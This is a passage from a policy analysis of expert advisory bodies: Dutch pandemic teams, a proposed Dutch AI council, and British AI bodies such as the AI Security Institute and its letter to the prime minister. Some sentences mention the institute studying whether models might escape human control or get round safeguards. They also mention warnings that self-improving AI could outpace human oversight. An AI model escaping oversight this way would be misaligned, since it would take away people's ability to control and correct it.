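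California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii also formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice, and several north-eastern states did much the same. Some states changed their laws so that insurance rules or pharmacists' powers could follow the recommendations of medical societies or the state health department instead of ACIP's. A larger group of governors set up the Governors Public Health Alliance, which later filed a brief in the appeal, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*. The main association of health insurers promised continued coverage until the end of 2026 for every vaccine that ACIP had recommended before its September 2025 votes.

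These arrangements kept vaccines available to many people, but a family's access can depend on its state and on whether its insurer chooses to cover them. No society or governor can add a vaccine to the federal list for Vaccines for Children. Doctors also have to explain to parents why two official-looking schedules disagree. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told the same conference as Walensky that the societies' advice was a necessary stopgap and that they lacked the resources to replace a properly constituted ACIP.

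## The Netherlands: a medical team, a societal team and a proposed AI council

By the end of the pandemic, the Netherlands had two official expert teams, one for the virus and one for the societal effects of fighting it. The second started too late to advise on a lockdown, and after less than two years the government decided to put it on standby. Two of its problems matter again in a Dutch campaign for an AI council: how fast social scientists can answer a minister, and who counts as an independent expert.

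### The Outbreak Management Team

The Outbreak Management Team (OMT) dates from 2004. The national public health institute, RIVM, convenes it when an infectious disease threatens the country. The director of RIVM's centre for infectious disease control chairs the team, a role Jaap van Dissel held during COVID-19. The other members are RIVM specialists and outside experts, and the chair invites more people depending on the subject. All members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their institutions. The team never votes but seeks consensus, and at the height of the crisis it sometimes gave advice within 48 hours, according to *Evaluatie Maatschappelijk Impact Team (MIT)* (de Craen, Ehrismann and colleagues, 2024), a consultancy's evaluation of the societal team.

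Before the advice went to the cabinet, an administrative meeting of senior officials, municipalities and regional health services considered whether it was workable. Ministers then decided. This looks much like the separation the BSE Inquiry wanted between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. But van Dissel, the official who chaired the experts, also briefed ministers and MPs in person, which made him the main interpreter of the experts' advice.

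In 2022 a dispute broke out because the health ministry had asked for changes to the OMT's texts. Some such requests are harmless, since an official who has to carry out a recommendation may notice that a sentence is ambiguous. But if a ministry gets a recommendation softened, ministers can claim to be following advice that their own staff helped to write. Members from universities and hospitals could refuse such requests more easily than the chair and the secretary, who both worked for RIVM, which belongs to the health ministry. Publishing the ministry's comments next to the final text would have let outsiders judge the ministry's influence.

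The complaint that did more to change the system was that the OMT had no lawyers to judge whether a curfew was proportionate, and no social scientists to say what closing schools would do to children. RIVM had a unit of behavioural scientists, but it worked outside the team. Within months of the first Dutch case, parliament was asking for a broader weighing of perspectives and values. The narrow membership mattered more because the prime minister said he did what the OMT advised, the remark that a Dutch adviser had objected to in the interviews by Colman and colleagues.

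### The Societal Impact Team

The government first tried to fill the gap without a new body, by running a "broad societal test" of proposed measures alongside the OMT's advice. From February 2021 the planning bureaus (government research institutes for economic, social and environmental policy) worked with RIVM on short papers about the social and economic effects. These papers went to the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

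Parliament still wanted a proper team. In May 2022 the MP Mirjam Bikker proposed a motion for one by the autumn, with a position equal to the OMT's. The Societal Impact Team (MIT, its Dutch initials) began work on 1 September 2022. It had ten members, including the chair, and five expert members from other public bodies.

| | OMT | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medical and epidemiological advice on infectious disease | Social and economic effects of measures against a pandemic |
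| Extra experts | Invited by the chair for each subject | Permanent, from three planning bureaus, the Social and Economic Council and RIVM's behavioural unit |
| Decisions | Consensus without a vote | Consensus if possible, but regular members can vote |
| Advises | RIVM's centre for infectious disease control | The top civil servant at the social affairs ministry |
| Can propose measures against the virus | Yes | In principle, no |

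Ministers called the MIT the OMT's counterpart, but the last row of the table shows a large difference. The OMT could, for example, propose closing the schools. The MIT could then say what this would do to pupils and parents and suggest ways to soften the damage, but it was not supposed to propose its own plan for controlling the virus. In an emergency it would therefore have spent most of its time responding to other people's proposals, and would probably have had a day or two to do so.

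Like the OMT, the MIT could advise without being asked. Its founding decree also promised that the government would consult it before introducing measures, a strong right on paper that Britain's vaccine committee lacks. But the MIT existed only through that ministerial decree, which would expire after two years unless the minister acted.

### What the evaluation found

As that date approached, the social affairs ministry hired the consultancy Andersson Elffers Felix to evaluate the MIT. De Craen and colleagues read its documents, interviewed 41 people and discussed their first results at two group meetings. The largest group of interviewees was the MIT's own members, experts and staff, which the researchers say they took into account where relevant. Their report is still better evidence of how the team saw its problems than of how good its advice was. They did not assess the quality of individual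 pieces of advice, which was outside their brief.

They concluded that the MIT had worked properly and quickly set up usable procedures. But its ambitions were more than its secretariat could support. The Netherlands Institute for Social Research, one of the planning bureaus, housed the staff, and its administration was not always suited to a crisis. The MIT's remit covered every social and economic effect of a pandemic, but the relevant research was scattered and had gaps, so its advice had less depth and supporting evidence than it might have had.

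De Craen and colleagues also found that the MIT had trouble gathering social research quickly and turning it into concrete advice. Several interviewees doubted that its urgent advice could ever have as much scientific support as the OMT's. They had good reason to doubt this, because the harm that a school closure does to a child may not show up for years, and researchers may disagree about how to measure it. Hospitals, by contrast, count admissions every day, and an epidemiologist can put the figures into an existing model.

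The MIT drew on the experience of people in the field to fill the gaps. This made its advice more practical, but the evaluation warned that relying on such knowledge could make the MIT seem less objective and so weaken its authority. For example, a head teacher who reports that pupils are falling behind is giving evidence, but also has an interest in what the government does next.

The MIT started after the worst of the pandemic was over, so it advised mostly on the aftermath, and nobody could say whether it would have helped in a real emergency. The cabinet took up several of its points. Almost everyone interviewed thought the team could be valuable in future, but this is a fairly weak endorsement because many of them worked for it.

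The evaluation was more sceptical about the MIT's role in long-term advice. It found that planning bureaus, other advisory councils and interest groups already filled, or could fill, any such role. It therefore recommended making the team dormant until the next pandemic, with the Netherlands Institute for Social Research responsible for maintaining it. The researchers saw little sense in abolishing the team because social and economic advice would be needed again with the next set of restrictions.

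De Craen and colleagues considered narrowing the remit and decided against it. A narrower MIT would probably write better advice but be less likely to fit the next crisis. They also saw no clear reason to extend the team to other kinds of crisis, where the research base might be too thin.

### From sleep to standby

The social affairs minister, Karien van Gennip, accepted most of this on 26 April 2024. Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024) announced that she would not renew the decree in its existing form. She preferred the word *waakstand*, roughly "standby", to the evaluators' "sleep mode", because the team had to be ready when the government called on it. To be ready, the team would need someone to keep the research up to date and know whom to contact. Van Gennip promised to look into both, as well as a suitable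 legal form and whether an existing organisation could host the team.

The minister judged the MIT's work more favourably than the evaluators had. She counted four formal pieces of advice and thought they had improved over time, but conceded that the MIT had done less on the economy than on social questions. She also repeated the evaluation's point about attendance. Separating good evidence from special pleading requires every member to be closely involved, and the MIT's members were not always.

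Parliament had asked for a team equal to the OMT. Two years later the OMT still had the support of RIVM, a permanent institute with its own laboratories and data, while the MIT was about to lose its active members and its secretariat. RIVM would go on studying infectious diseases between outbreaks whatever happened to the OMT, whereas nobody worked permanently on the MIT's subject. Legal status had little to do with the difference, since no act of parliament protected either team from being reorganised.

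### The motion for an AI council

In a debate on 29 September 2025, two MPs, Barbara Kathmann of GreenLeft-Labour and Jesse Six Dijkstra of New Social Contract, called for an AI council of independent experts who would advise proactively. Parliament had already asked the government to study the idea. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) argued in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* that the government had a "blind spot" on AI and that an independent council could point out new trends, opportunities and risks sooner. The half-page motion does not specify who would choose the experts, what they could see, or whether ministers would have to answer them.

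The House of Representatives adopted the motion on 2 October against the advice of Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible for digital policy. Motions do not legally bind the Dutch government, but by custom it explains what it will do with one it has opposed. Van Marum did so on 9 December in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He wrote that several institutions already advised the government on AI and that he wanted to avoid new structures that would overlap or interfere with each other. To carry out the motion, he would turn to the NDS-Raad, a new council that advises on the national digitalisation strategy.

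Assigning AI to the NDS-Raad, the strategy's own advisers, was a minimal way to carry out the motion. The council has outside experts from business and research, but also government members who lead work on particular priorities, including AI. An official who leads the government's AI work can be a very useful council member, but cannot be an independent critic of that work. The strategy is an agreement between four levels of government and the public agencies that deliver services, so much of it concerns how the state runs its own computer systems. In the lower house's September debate, one MP had called the strategy only a beginning (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

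The council's first year did little to change this impression. An official note by the Directie Bestuurlijke en Politieke Zaken (2026) listed "advisory function" and "NDS-Raad" as a single topic in a letter to parliament that spring. In May the NDS-Raad published advice on a proposed central digital service for government. DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a government letter of 10 July, responds to the advice point by point. The government accepted three of the four main recommendations and explained why it rejected the fourth, which would have made the service responsible for helping to pay to replace old systems. This response is close to what a duty to reply would require. But the advice was about government IT, and the letter's AI section does not mention the motion for an AI council.

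### The petition of January 2026

After the October 2025 election, supporters of an AI council took their proposal to the coalition talks. On 21 January 2026, Marleen Huysman, who works on digital innovation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and other AI experts published a petition to Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks. They asked her to include a permanent, independent AI council in the coalition agreement. More than fifty professors and other experts signed the petition, according to VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026).

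The petition is much more specific than the motion. The council would have a statutory mandate to advise on legislation and policy, and could do so on its own initiative. It would look at whether plans were feasible, whether democratic institutions could oversee them, and how far the country depended on foreign technology. It would bring together the AI councils of other European countries. Its first subjects would be regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which companies test products within the rules), digital sovereignty, and the effects of AI on courts, healthcare and education.

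Members would come from education, universities and civil society. The council would work closely with industry, but no individual company would have a seat, whereas Canada's AI council has included company executives. The signatories wanted to prevent conflicts of interest. Their rule removes the most obvious one, but it would not cover a professor whose laboratory receives money from a technology company. The signatories also have an interest of their own, because the council would advise on investment in AI and universities would probably get some of that money. Academics could still be suitable members, but they would have to declare their ties like anyone else.

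The statutory mandate would fix the weakness that let the MIT lapse. The proposal is apparently modelled on the *Kaderwet adviescolleges*, the general Dutch act on advisory bodies. Under that act, parliament has to pass a law to create a permanent council, and ministers are supposed to tell parliament how they respond to its advice within three months. Ministers would therefore have a duty to respond to an AI council of this kind from the start, but the act would not give the council power to demand documents from companies. VU Amsterdam's account of the petition does not mention such a power either.

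### What the coalition and the cabinet decided

The coalition agreement had a chapter on digital policy, with plans for an AI computing centre in the north of the country, better pay for government IT specialists and a minimum age for social media. The chapter did not include an AI council.

The coalition had no general objection to new bodies. In its agreement, it set up a state commission on poor results in schools, left long-term healthcare reform to another commission, and promised the central digital service on which the NDS-Raad later advised. Kathmann had proposed that service in the same debate as the AI council, and van Marum had advised against both motions. Only the digital service survived the change of government. It was meant to make government work better, which every new cabinet wants, while an AI council would mainly have told the cabinet what it was getting wrong.

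By the autumn, ministers were more interested in an AI safety institute. In September 2026, Prime Minister Jetten backed a proposal for one from Laurens Dassen, who leads the small pro-European party Volt. Dassen had complained in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* that politicians treated AI as just another promising innovation and that parliament showed an alarming lack of urgency. Nieuws.nl reported that Jetten would prefer to set up the institute with countries such as France, Britain and Germany, which already have one.

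The Dutch cabinet's long-awaited vision for AI, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed on 6 November. It was more cautious than Jetten had been, and Dassen called it a "toothless tiger". *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the cabinet was still exploring whether to create an institute modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, and expected an advisory report in December. The only sum of money in the 28-page letter was the €120 million that the cabinet had already set aside in September for a European AI project.

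IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) adds that the public will be able to give views on the opportunities and limits of AI through a government website in 2027 and 2028. Neither Gore-Langton nor IO+ reported plans for an AI council. More than a year after parliament voted for one, the Netherlands had a council on government digitalisation, a possible safety institute and a promise of online consultation.

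The Netherlands would still need a council alongside the institute. IO+ describes the institute's purpose as identifying and tackling new risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, which is work for people who can examine models. If the institute's tests showed that a new model made certain cyberattacks much easier, someone would still have to advise on whether Dutch hospitals should stop using products built on that model, who would be liable if they did not, and whether the cabinet's response was good enough. The institute's staff could help with the first two questions, but hardly with the third if they worked for a ministry.

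A council without an institute would have the opposite problem. Its members could criticise the cabinet freely, but would have to rely on the results that companies and foreign institutes chose to share. If the government can fund only one, there is a good case for starting with the institute because evidence is the scarcer resource, though that case is weaker if the institute's findings stay inside government.

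### Do existing councils already cover AI?

Van Marum's objection should be taken seriously, because the Netherlands has many advisers. He listed the Scientific Council for Government Policy, the Social and Economic Council, the Cyber Security Council, two planning bureaus and the national audit office. He left out the Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society and informs parliament about them, and the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which had published advice on AI and foreign policy six months earlier.

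That last council shows that a general advisory body can give pointed advice on AI. Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (2025) acknowledged AI's enormous potential but told the government that its foreign policy should also address the harm AI could do to democracy and the rule of law. In its reply that December, the Dutch cabinet endorsed the analysis in full and said it was therefore developing an international AI strategy. The advice may have shaped that strategy but didn't prompt it, because the cabinet had already promised one in response to a motion by Six Dijkstra in May 2024.

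Other councils have also had influence. For example, the coalition agreement adopted the Cyber Security Council's advice to put cybersecurity under central direction. The evaluation of the MIT also supports van Marum, because it found that existing institutions could do the team's long-term work.

His list is less convincing given each institution's purpose. The audit office examines how the government has spent money and carried out policy, usually afterwards. The planning bureaus do research. In the Social and Economic Council, employers and unions negotiate with each other and with independent members appointed by the government, a process that suits questions about work better than questions about a model's safeguards. All of these institutions approach AI through another subject, and none is responsible for following the technology itself and warning the cabinet of important changes.

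Timing is a further difficulty. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra had argued that a council would notice things *sooner*, but van Marum's reply addressed overlap, not speed. To show that others were already advising on AI, he cited two reports, including the Social and Economic Council's advice on AI and work. The Dutch cabinet's response, *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), came out on 6 November 2026, almost eleven months after he cited the advice. A change of government explains part of the delay, and an AI council might have waited just as long for a response. But the AI models used at work changed considerably over that period.

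The petitioners answered the objection about overlap by saying that a council could prevent fragmentation among the existing advisers. That would require the other advisers to give up some of their work or agree on a division of labour; otherwise the cabinet would just have another report to answer. A cheaper option would be to give an existing body, such as the Scientific Council for Government Policy, a permanent AI committee with its own staff and the right to publish quickly. This would resolve most of van Marum's objection and achieve much of the motion's purpose, though the committee would have to compete with the parent body's other subjects for money and attention.

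### What the MIT's experience means for a mixed council

During the pandemic the Dutch government put medical scientists in one team and social scientists and economists in another. Under the petition's proposal, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists would sit on the same council. The clear advantage is that a lawyer who hears an engineer explain what a test measured can object before the advice is final, instead of responding to a finished text two days later. It would also keep one discipline from having years to establish itself as *the* science while the others campaigned for their own team.

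With two teams, however, the cabinet could at least see when public health and schooling conflicted, because each team advised it separately. A mixed council would settle many such conflicts without ministers seeing them, unless it published its technical assessment and its social and legal assessment as separate parts of the same advice.

Mixing the disciplines would also not make social evidence arrive faster. Suppose a supplier plans to install a new model in Dutch hospitals next month. Computer scientists could measure its error rate within days, but finding out whether doctors eventually stop checking its work might take a year. When a meeting has to end with a recommendation, the view of those who have numbers tends to prevail, much as one of Colman and colleagues' British interviewees found.

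The AI council proposed in the petition would duplicate existing advisers most if it wrote long reports on AI and the labour market, or AI and the courts. It would add most by responding quickly when a new model or product appeared. But the MIT's interviewees doubted they could deliver quick advice with a social and legal component. This was a judgement that was never tested, because the MIT never faced a real emergency. Still, most of the people who expressed views on the team were sympathetic to it, which makes their doubts harder to dismiss.

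The remedy is routine work that takes years. A council would need to start collecting evidence before anyone asks for it, for example by following the same hospitals, schools and courts as they adopt AI. Then, when a minister has a question about a new product, social scientists can compare it with what happened with earlier ones. The MIT was still working on advice about how to build such a knowledge base when van Gennip announced that the team would go on standby.

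The planned seats for civil society need more thought as well. The evaluation of the MIT warned that scientific knowledge, practical experience and interests are hard to separate in social questions. A patients' organisation knows things about hospital software that professors do not, but it also has members to satisfy and campaigns to run. Companies could reasonably ask why such an organisation gets a seat when they do not. The petitioners could correctly answer that most companies stand to make money from the advice, while few patients' groups do. They would have a better answer if members from civil society served in a personal capacity, as the MIT's members did, and if all organisations gave their evidence in writing.

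Staffing may matter more than any of this. The MIT's remit was too wide for its small secretariat, even though that remit covered only pandemics. The proposed AI council would deal with courts, hospitals, schools, regulation, investment and dependence on foreign technology, and would convene its European counterparts. Most of its members would be professors with other jobs. Unless it had a large permanent staff or picked a few subjects each year, it would soon write the kind of broad, lightly supported advice that the evaluators criticised the MIT for.

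## British expert bodies on AI, 2019 to 2026

Britain has already tried something like the AI council that Dutch experts asked for in 2026. From 2019, two groups of outside experts, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, advised ministers on AI. The government let both lapse in the summer of 2023 and put its money into its own team that tests AI models.

### The AI Council

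The AI Council was a non-statutory committee, and two cabinet ministers confirmed its members. The government's page on the *AI Council* lists 19 members. Six worked for companies, including BT, Mastercard and the AI developer DeepMind, and most of the rest came from universities and public bodies. The chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, had co-founded the technology events company CogX. Members sat as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers.

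The council's mandate mixed advice with promotion. Ministers wanted it to advise them on the opportunities and challenges of AI and watch for new technologies, but also to support the industry's growth and encourage businesses to adopt its products. One of its three main areas of work was improving public understanding of AI and "tackling negative perceptions" to boost confidence. This work would conflict with its advisory role if it decided that some of the negative perceptions were correct. The Office for AI, the government unit that the council was supposed to advise, also served as its secretariat.

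The AI Council's best-known product was the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which called for a national AI strategy. The government published one that September. The council also worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on legal arrangements for sharing data, and with the Alan Turing Institute on a survey of people in the field. During the pandemic it told ministers what AI start-ups needed. In its closing statement, also headed *AI Council* (2023), the government credited the council with a key role in the strategy and in the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. That credit may be generous, as governments often are to departing advisers, but the council had at least called publicly for the strategy beforehand.

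In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called on ministers to dissolve the council. Carter, in *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*, quotes their argument that the government's advisers had failed to see where AI was going, and had missed both the transformer and its use as the basis of today's large language models until ChatGPT was in the news. Blair and Hague wanted ministers to give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies".

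The complaint was partly fair. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, before the council existed, but OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the council was supposed to notice such developments. The proposed remedy is harder to understand, because the council already had a senior executive from DeepMind, one of the few companies that understood the technology best, and almost a third of its members worked in business. If the council missed the importance of language models, a shortage of industry members was probably not the reason. The council was part-time, had no researchers of its own, and also had to cover skills, data sharing and public attitudes, so it could easily have missed their importance whoever its members were.

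The council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023. The March white paper had already promised a review of the council's role, so Blair and Hague may have hastened its end but did not start the process. The members' terms, which could last up to three years, were also running out, and ministers did not appoint successors, a decision that needed no vote in Parliament.

The technology department said it would set up a wider group of expert advisers and invite former council members to help as individuals. This kept their knowledge available to officials. But as individual advisers they would answer the questions officials brought, without the council's ability to publish a roadmap under its own name that ministers then had to deal with.

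### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the November 2017 budget to advise on the rules for AI and data. Ministers intended to put it on a statutory footing once it was established, and they promised to consider its recommendations and respond to them in public. These plans would have given Britain a statutory expert body on AI and the government something close to a duty to reply to it.

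The centre started work in 2018 inside the culture and digital department, with civil servants as staff and a board of outside members. Roger Taylor, an expert on public data, was the first chair. The board's members were more varied than the AI Council's and included a bishop, a philosopher and a fertility doctor.

In November 2020 the centre published a review of bias in decisions that people make with algorithms' help, in areas such as hiring and policing. It recommended requiring public bodies to disclose when they use algorithms in important decisions about individuals. The government responded in 2021 with a standard form for these disclosures, but let each public body decide whether to use it. In February 2024 the government said that central government departments would have to use the form. So the centre did affect policy, although the requirement took more than three years to arrive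 and was narrower than the centre had recommended.

Parliament never passed a law to make the centre independent. Bills of this kind compete for parliamentary time with a government's other plans, and few voters would have noticed that this one was missing. The centre also became more useful to its department over the years, because its staff could help organisations with practical projects as well as write reviews. This gave ministers a reason to keep the staff but no reason to keep the board.

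The board ended in September 2023, with little publicity. Its staff carried on, and in February 2024 the government renamed them the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name that describes a team helping people to use AI. If a statute had established the board, ministers would have had to go to Parliament to abolish it, though a statute would not have guaranteed good advice.

### From outside advisers to government testers

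The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in the spring of 2023. Carter gives its initial funding as £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that the department had one full-time specialist in frontier AI when he arrived. He recruited researchers from companies and universities at salaries closer to what they could earn elsewhere, much as Brundage and Bryson had recommended for the United States in 2016.

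The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its researchers test whether models can help people make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems or get round a developer's safeguards. They also study whether models might escape human control. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on the results.

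This deals with much of what Blair and Hague complained about. Researchers who run a model every day do not have to wait for the news to report what it can do, and they can produce a series of measurements that a committee of professors meeting every few weeks could not. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) describes one of the institute's measures, the length of the computer security tasks that AI can complete by itself. At first this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still.

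The institute's weakness is that it depends on companies' consent. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release. The institute cannot demand an unreleased model or a company's internal records. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the launch. The government stressed at the outset that the institute was not a regulator.

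Companies have reasons to cooperate, since the institute's staff may find faults they have missed and a refusal would look bad. A voluntary arrangement also probably gets researchers more informal help than a legal order would. But it lets each company decide which model the institute sees, how long before launch, and with how much access, and a company with something to hide is most likely to offer less.

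In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would legislate to make the companies' promises binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it more freedom from ministers. In July 2026 the institute was still part of a department.

That month a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The change required no act of parliament. At the end of November, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of the former technology department.

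### Vallance's AI Taskforce

The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, and Burnham made Patrick Vallance its chair. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, because it showed what an "empowered unit" answering to the prime minister could achieve. The AI Taskforce is not a SAGE for AI, although Vallance chaired SAGE during COVID-19.

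Vallance proposed the Vaccine Taskforce and helped run it in its first weeks, in April 2020. The venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired it from May, when it was choosing which vaccines to buy. The announcement nevertheless describes Vallance as best known for leading the taskforce.

Anyone could check whether the Vaccine Taskforce had done its job, which was to get Britain effective vaccines as soon as possible. It recruited people from industry, signed contracts with manufacturers before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked, and paid for factories and trials. Other bodies made the judgements that might have hindered its work. The medicines regulator decided whether a vaccine was safe and effective enough to use, and the vaccine committee, JCVI, advised on who should get it first. The taskforce could therefore put all its effort into supply. If a vaccine had turned out to be dangerous,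 people with no stake in the contracts would have been responsible for stopping it.

One body can't easily both deliver a goal set by ministers and advise them on whether to pursue it. A delivery taskforce succeeds by reaching the goal, while an advisory group may do its best work by telling ministers that the goal is a bad idea or that nobody knows enough to pursue it yet. A team that has spent a year and a large budget getting hospitals to adopt a product is badly placed to say that the hospitals should have waited.

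The AI Taskforce is a delivery body. Its remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and it directs and implements the government's AI strategy, including the adoption of AI across the public sector. These goals are much vaguer than buying vaccines, where ministers could measure progress by counting doses. If they counted AI installations in the same way, a department could appear to make progress by installing a system in thousands of offices without improving the service.

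The lines of command are also less clear than the comparison suggests. Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce, which reports both to him and to the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) then reported in August that Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant and the first director of the AI Security Institute, would lead it. Presumably Ilott manages the staff, Narayan is politically accountable for the work, and Vallance brings authority and outside contacts, but the published descriptions do not make clear who decides when the three disagree.

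The government also did not announce a panel of outside experts as members. It had said a prime ministerial adviser on AI would support the taskforce. Jade Leung, who held that post, left it at the end of September for personal reasons, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said a successor would follow in due course. Leung became security adviser to the taskforce and vice-chair of the institute, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. She helped build the institute and knows its work well. But the taskforce, which promotes AI in government, now takes its security advice from a senior figure in the institute, which tests AI, and both belong to the same office.

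Vallance had been a minister in the previous government until that summer. During the pandemic he was an official who could say that he gave scientific advice and left policy to others. As chair of the taskforce he is helping to carry out a policy, so his scientific reputation does not make the taskforce's publications independent advice. The taskforce has no statutory powers of its own and relies on Burnham's backing and the Cabinet Office's influence over other departments.

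James Ball, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, doubted that this influence would be enough. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported that the business department took emerging technologies and AI adoption in the economy, the culture department took the government's own AI development team, and the centre of government took the institute and the taskforce. Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member, and it was unclear how much of this work he would oversee from day to day. Ball warned that the government might have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp it, and cited the practical concerns of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.

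The old department was not very successful. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who criticised it for low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to big American technology companies. The government's reason for the change is also sensible: AI affects every department's work and should not sit in a separate one. Ball was writing a week after the announcement, when confusion is normal. One consultant told him he did not expect to get any work done before September or October.

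By the end of November the taskforce had little to show in public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham's main AI announcement of the autumn, does not mention it. The announcement creates a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and gives the AI Security Institute the job of proposing international standards. Governments often use cabinet committees to make departments agree, so Burnham may have come to share some of Ball's worry. Four months is too short to judge a taskforce that has to change public services, but the Vaccine Taskforce had deals for several vaccines within four months.

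### The institute's letter to the prime minister

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter on 29 November, the day before that announcement. The letter is the best evidence so far of how the institute advises the prime minister it now works for.

They warned that companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models, which had brought AI that improves itself without human involvement much closer. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

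The institute could measure some of this itself, such as the growing length of the security tasks, because it only needed to run the models. It could not see how much of the research inside a company was being done by AI, so the letter used the companies' own figures, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares, and Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work. These figures may well be right, but the companies chose what to count and when to publish it. The institute's most serious warning depended partly on these figures, and it had no power to inspect the records behind them.

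Burnham quickly told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", and promised to seek an agreement on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An outside council would have struggled to get that kind of attention within a day. The institute's place near the prime minister made its advice highly salient, to use Cash and colleagues' term.

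The institute's independence is less certain. Burnham asked it to publish the letter, and his office put all four pages online that afternoon, which was quicker than the release of the BSE working party's report in 1989. But the decision to publish was Burnham's, and he had little reason to withhold a warning that supported what he wanted to do next. A letter that called his plan to spread AI through the public services reckless would be a harder test of the institute's independence, and its staff have no statutory right to publish one against a prime minister's wishes. They do publish a lot of technical research, which gives outsiders some means of noticing if the official line begins to differ from the evidence.

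Burnham read the letter's caveat about high uncertainty to the MPs, but his office's announcement left it out and kept the reference to the tipping point. The BSE caveat was lost in much the same way, though in that case its loss reassured people. Anyone could look up the letter's original wording.

One of Burnham's four principles for an international agreement is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He offered help with such checks from the institute, which is independent of the developers but not of the government. He also asked companies to be open, but announced no power to make them cooperate.

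### The commission on AI in healthcare

In medicine, Britain returned to seeking outside advice. On 26 September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, launched a commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes the commission as an expert, non-statutory advisory body.

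The usual way of approving a medical device does not suit AI very well. A regulator can examine a hip implant once and expect others of the same model to behave the same way. AI software may change with every update, and a tool that reads scans accurately in one hospital may do worse in another with different machines and patients. Some products are also hard to classify. The MHRA gave the example of ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Such a tool resembles a typing aid but can injure a patient if it records the wrong dose.

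The commission's core group had 12 members. The chair was Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who runs a research centre on the regulation of medical AI, and his deputy was Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The others included a GP, an epidemiologist, a lawyer who writes about technology and the professions, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge computer scientist who had also sat on the AI Council. Two members came from American health organisations. The group suited its subject better than the AI Council had, because its members knew how hospitals buy software, how doctors use it and what happens when it goes wrong.

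The commission's weak point was its closeness to the regulator. The MHRA set it up and provided its secretariat. Denniston and another member, Gabriella Spinelli, ran centres for regulatory science, a field whose researchers work closely with regulators. The MHRA also presented the commission as a way to speed up the health service's use of AI and help the life sciences industry grow, so the members knew which conclusions it would welcome. The deputy chair, a patient safety commissioner, offered some protection against that, since her job is to speak up for patients who have been harmed.

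The group was to meet monthly and publish summaries of its discussions, supported by specialist working groups. It could also recommend interim guidance on urgent questions before finishing its report. That is useful for a fast-moving technology, because hospitals were already buying voice tools and could not wait a year for complete rules.

The commission reported on 10 September 2026. According to ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), it emphasised responsibility throughout a product's life and across the health system. Under that approach, a developer's duties continue after approval, and a hospital has to know whether its staff are using the product safely. The article argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough, because safety also depends on who is using it, where and for what.

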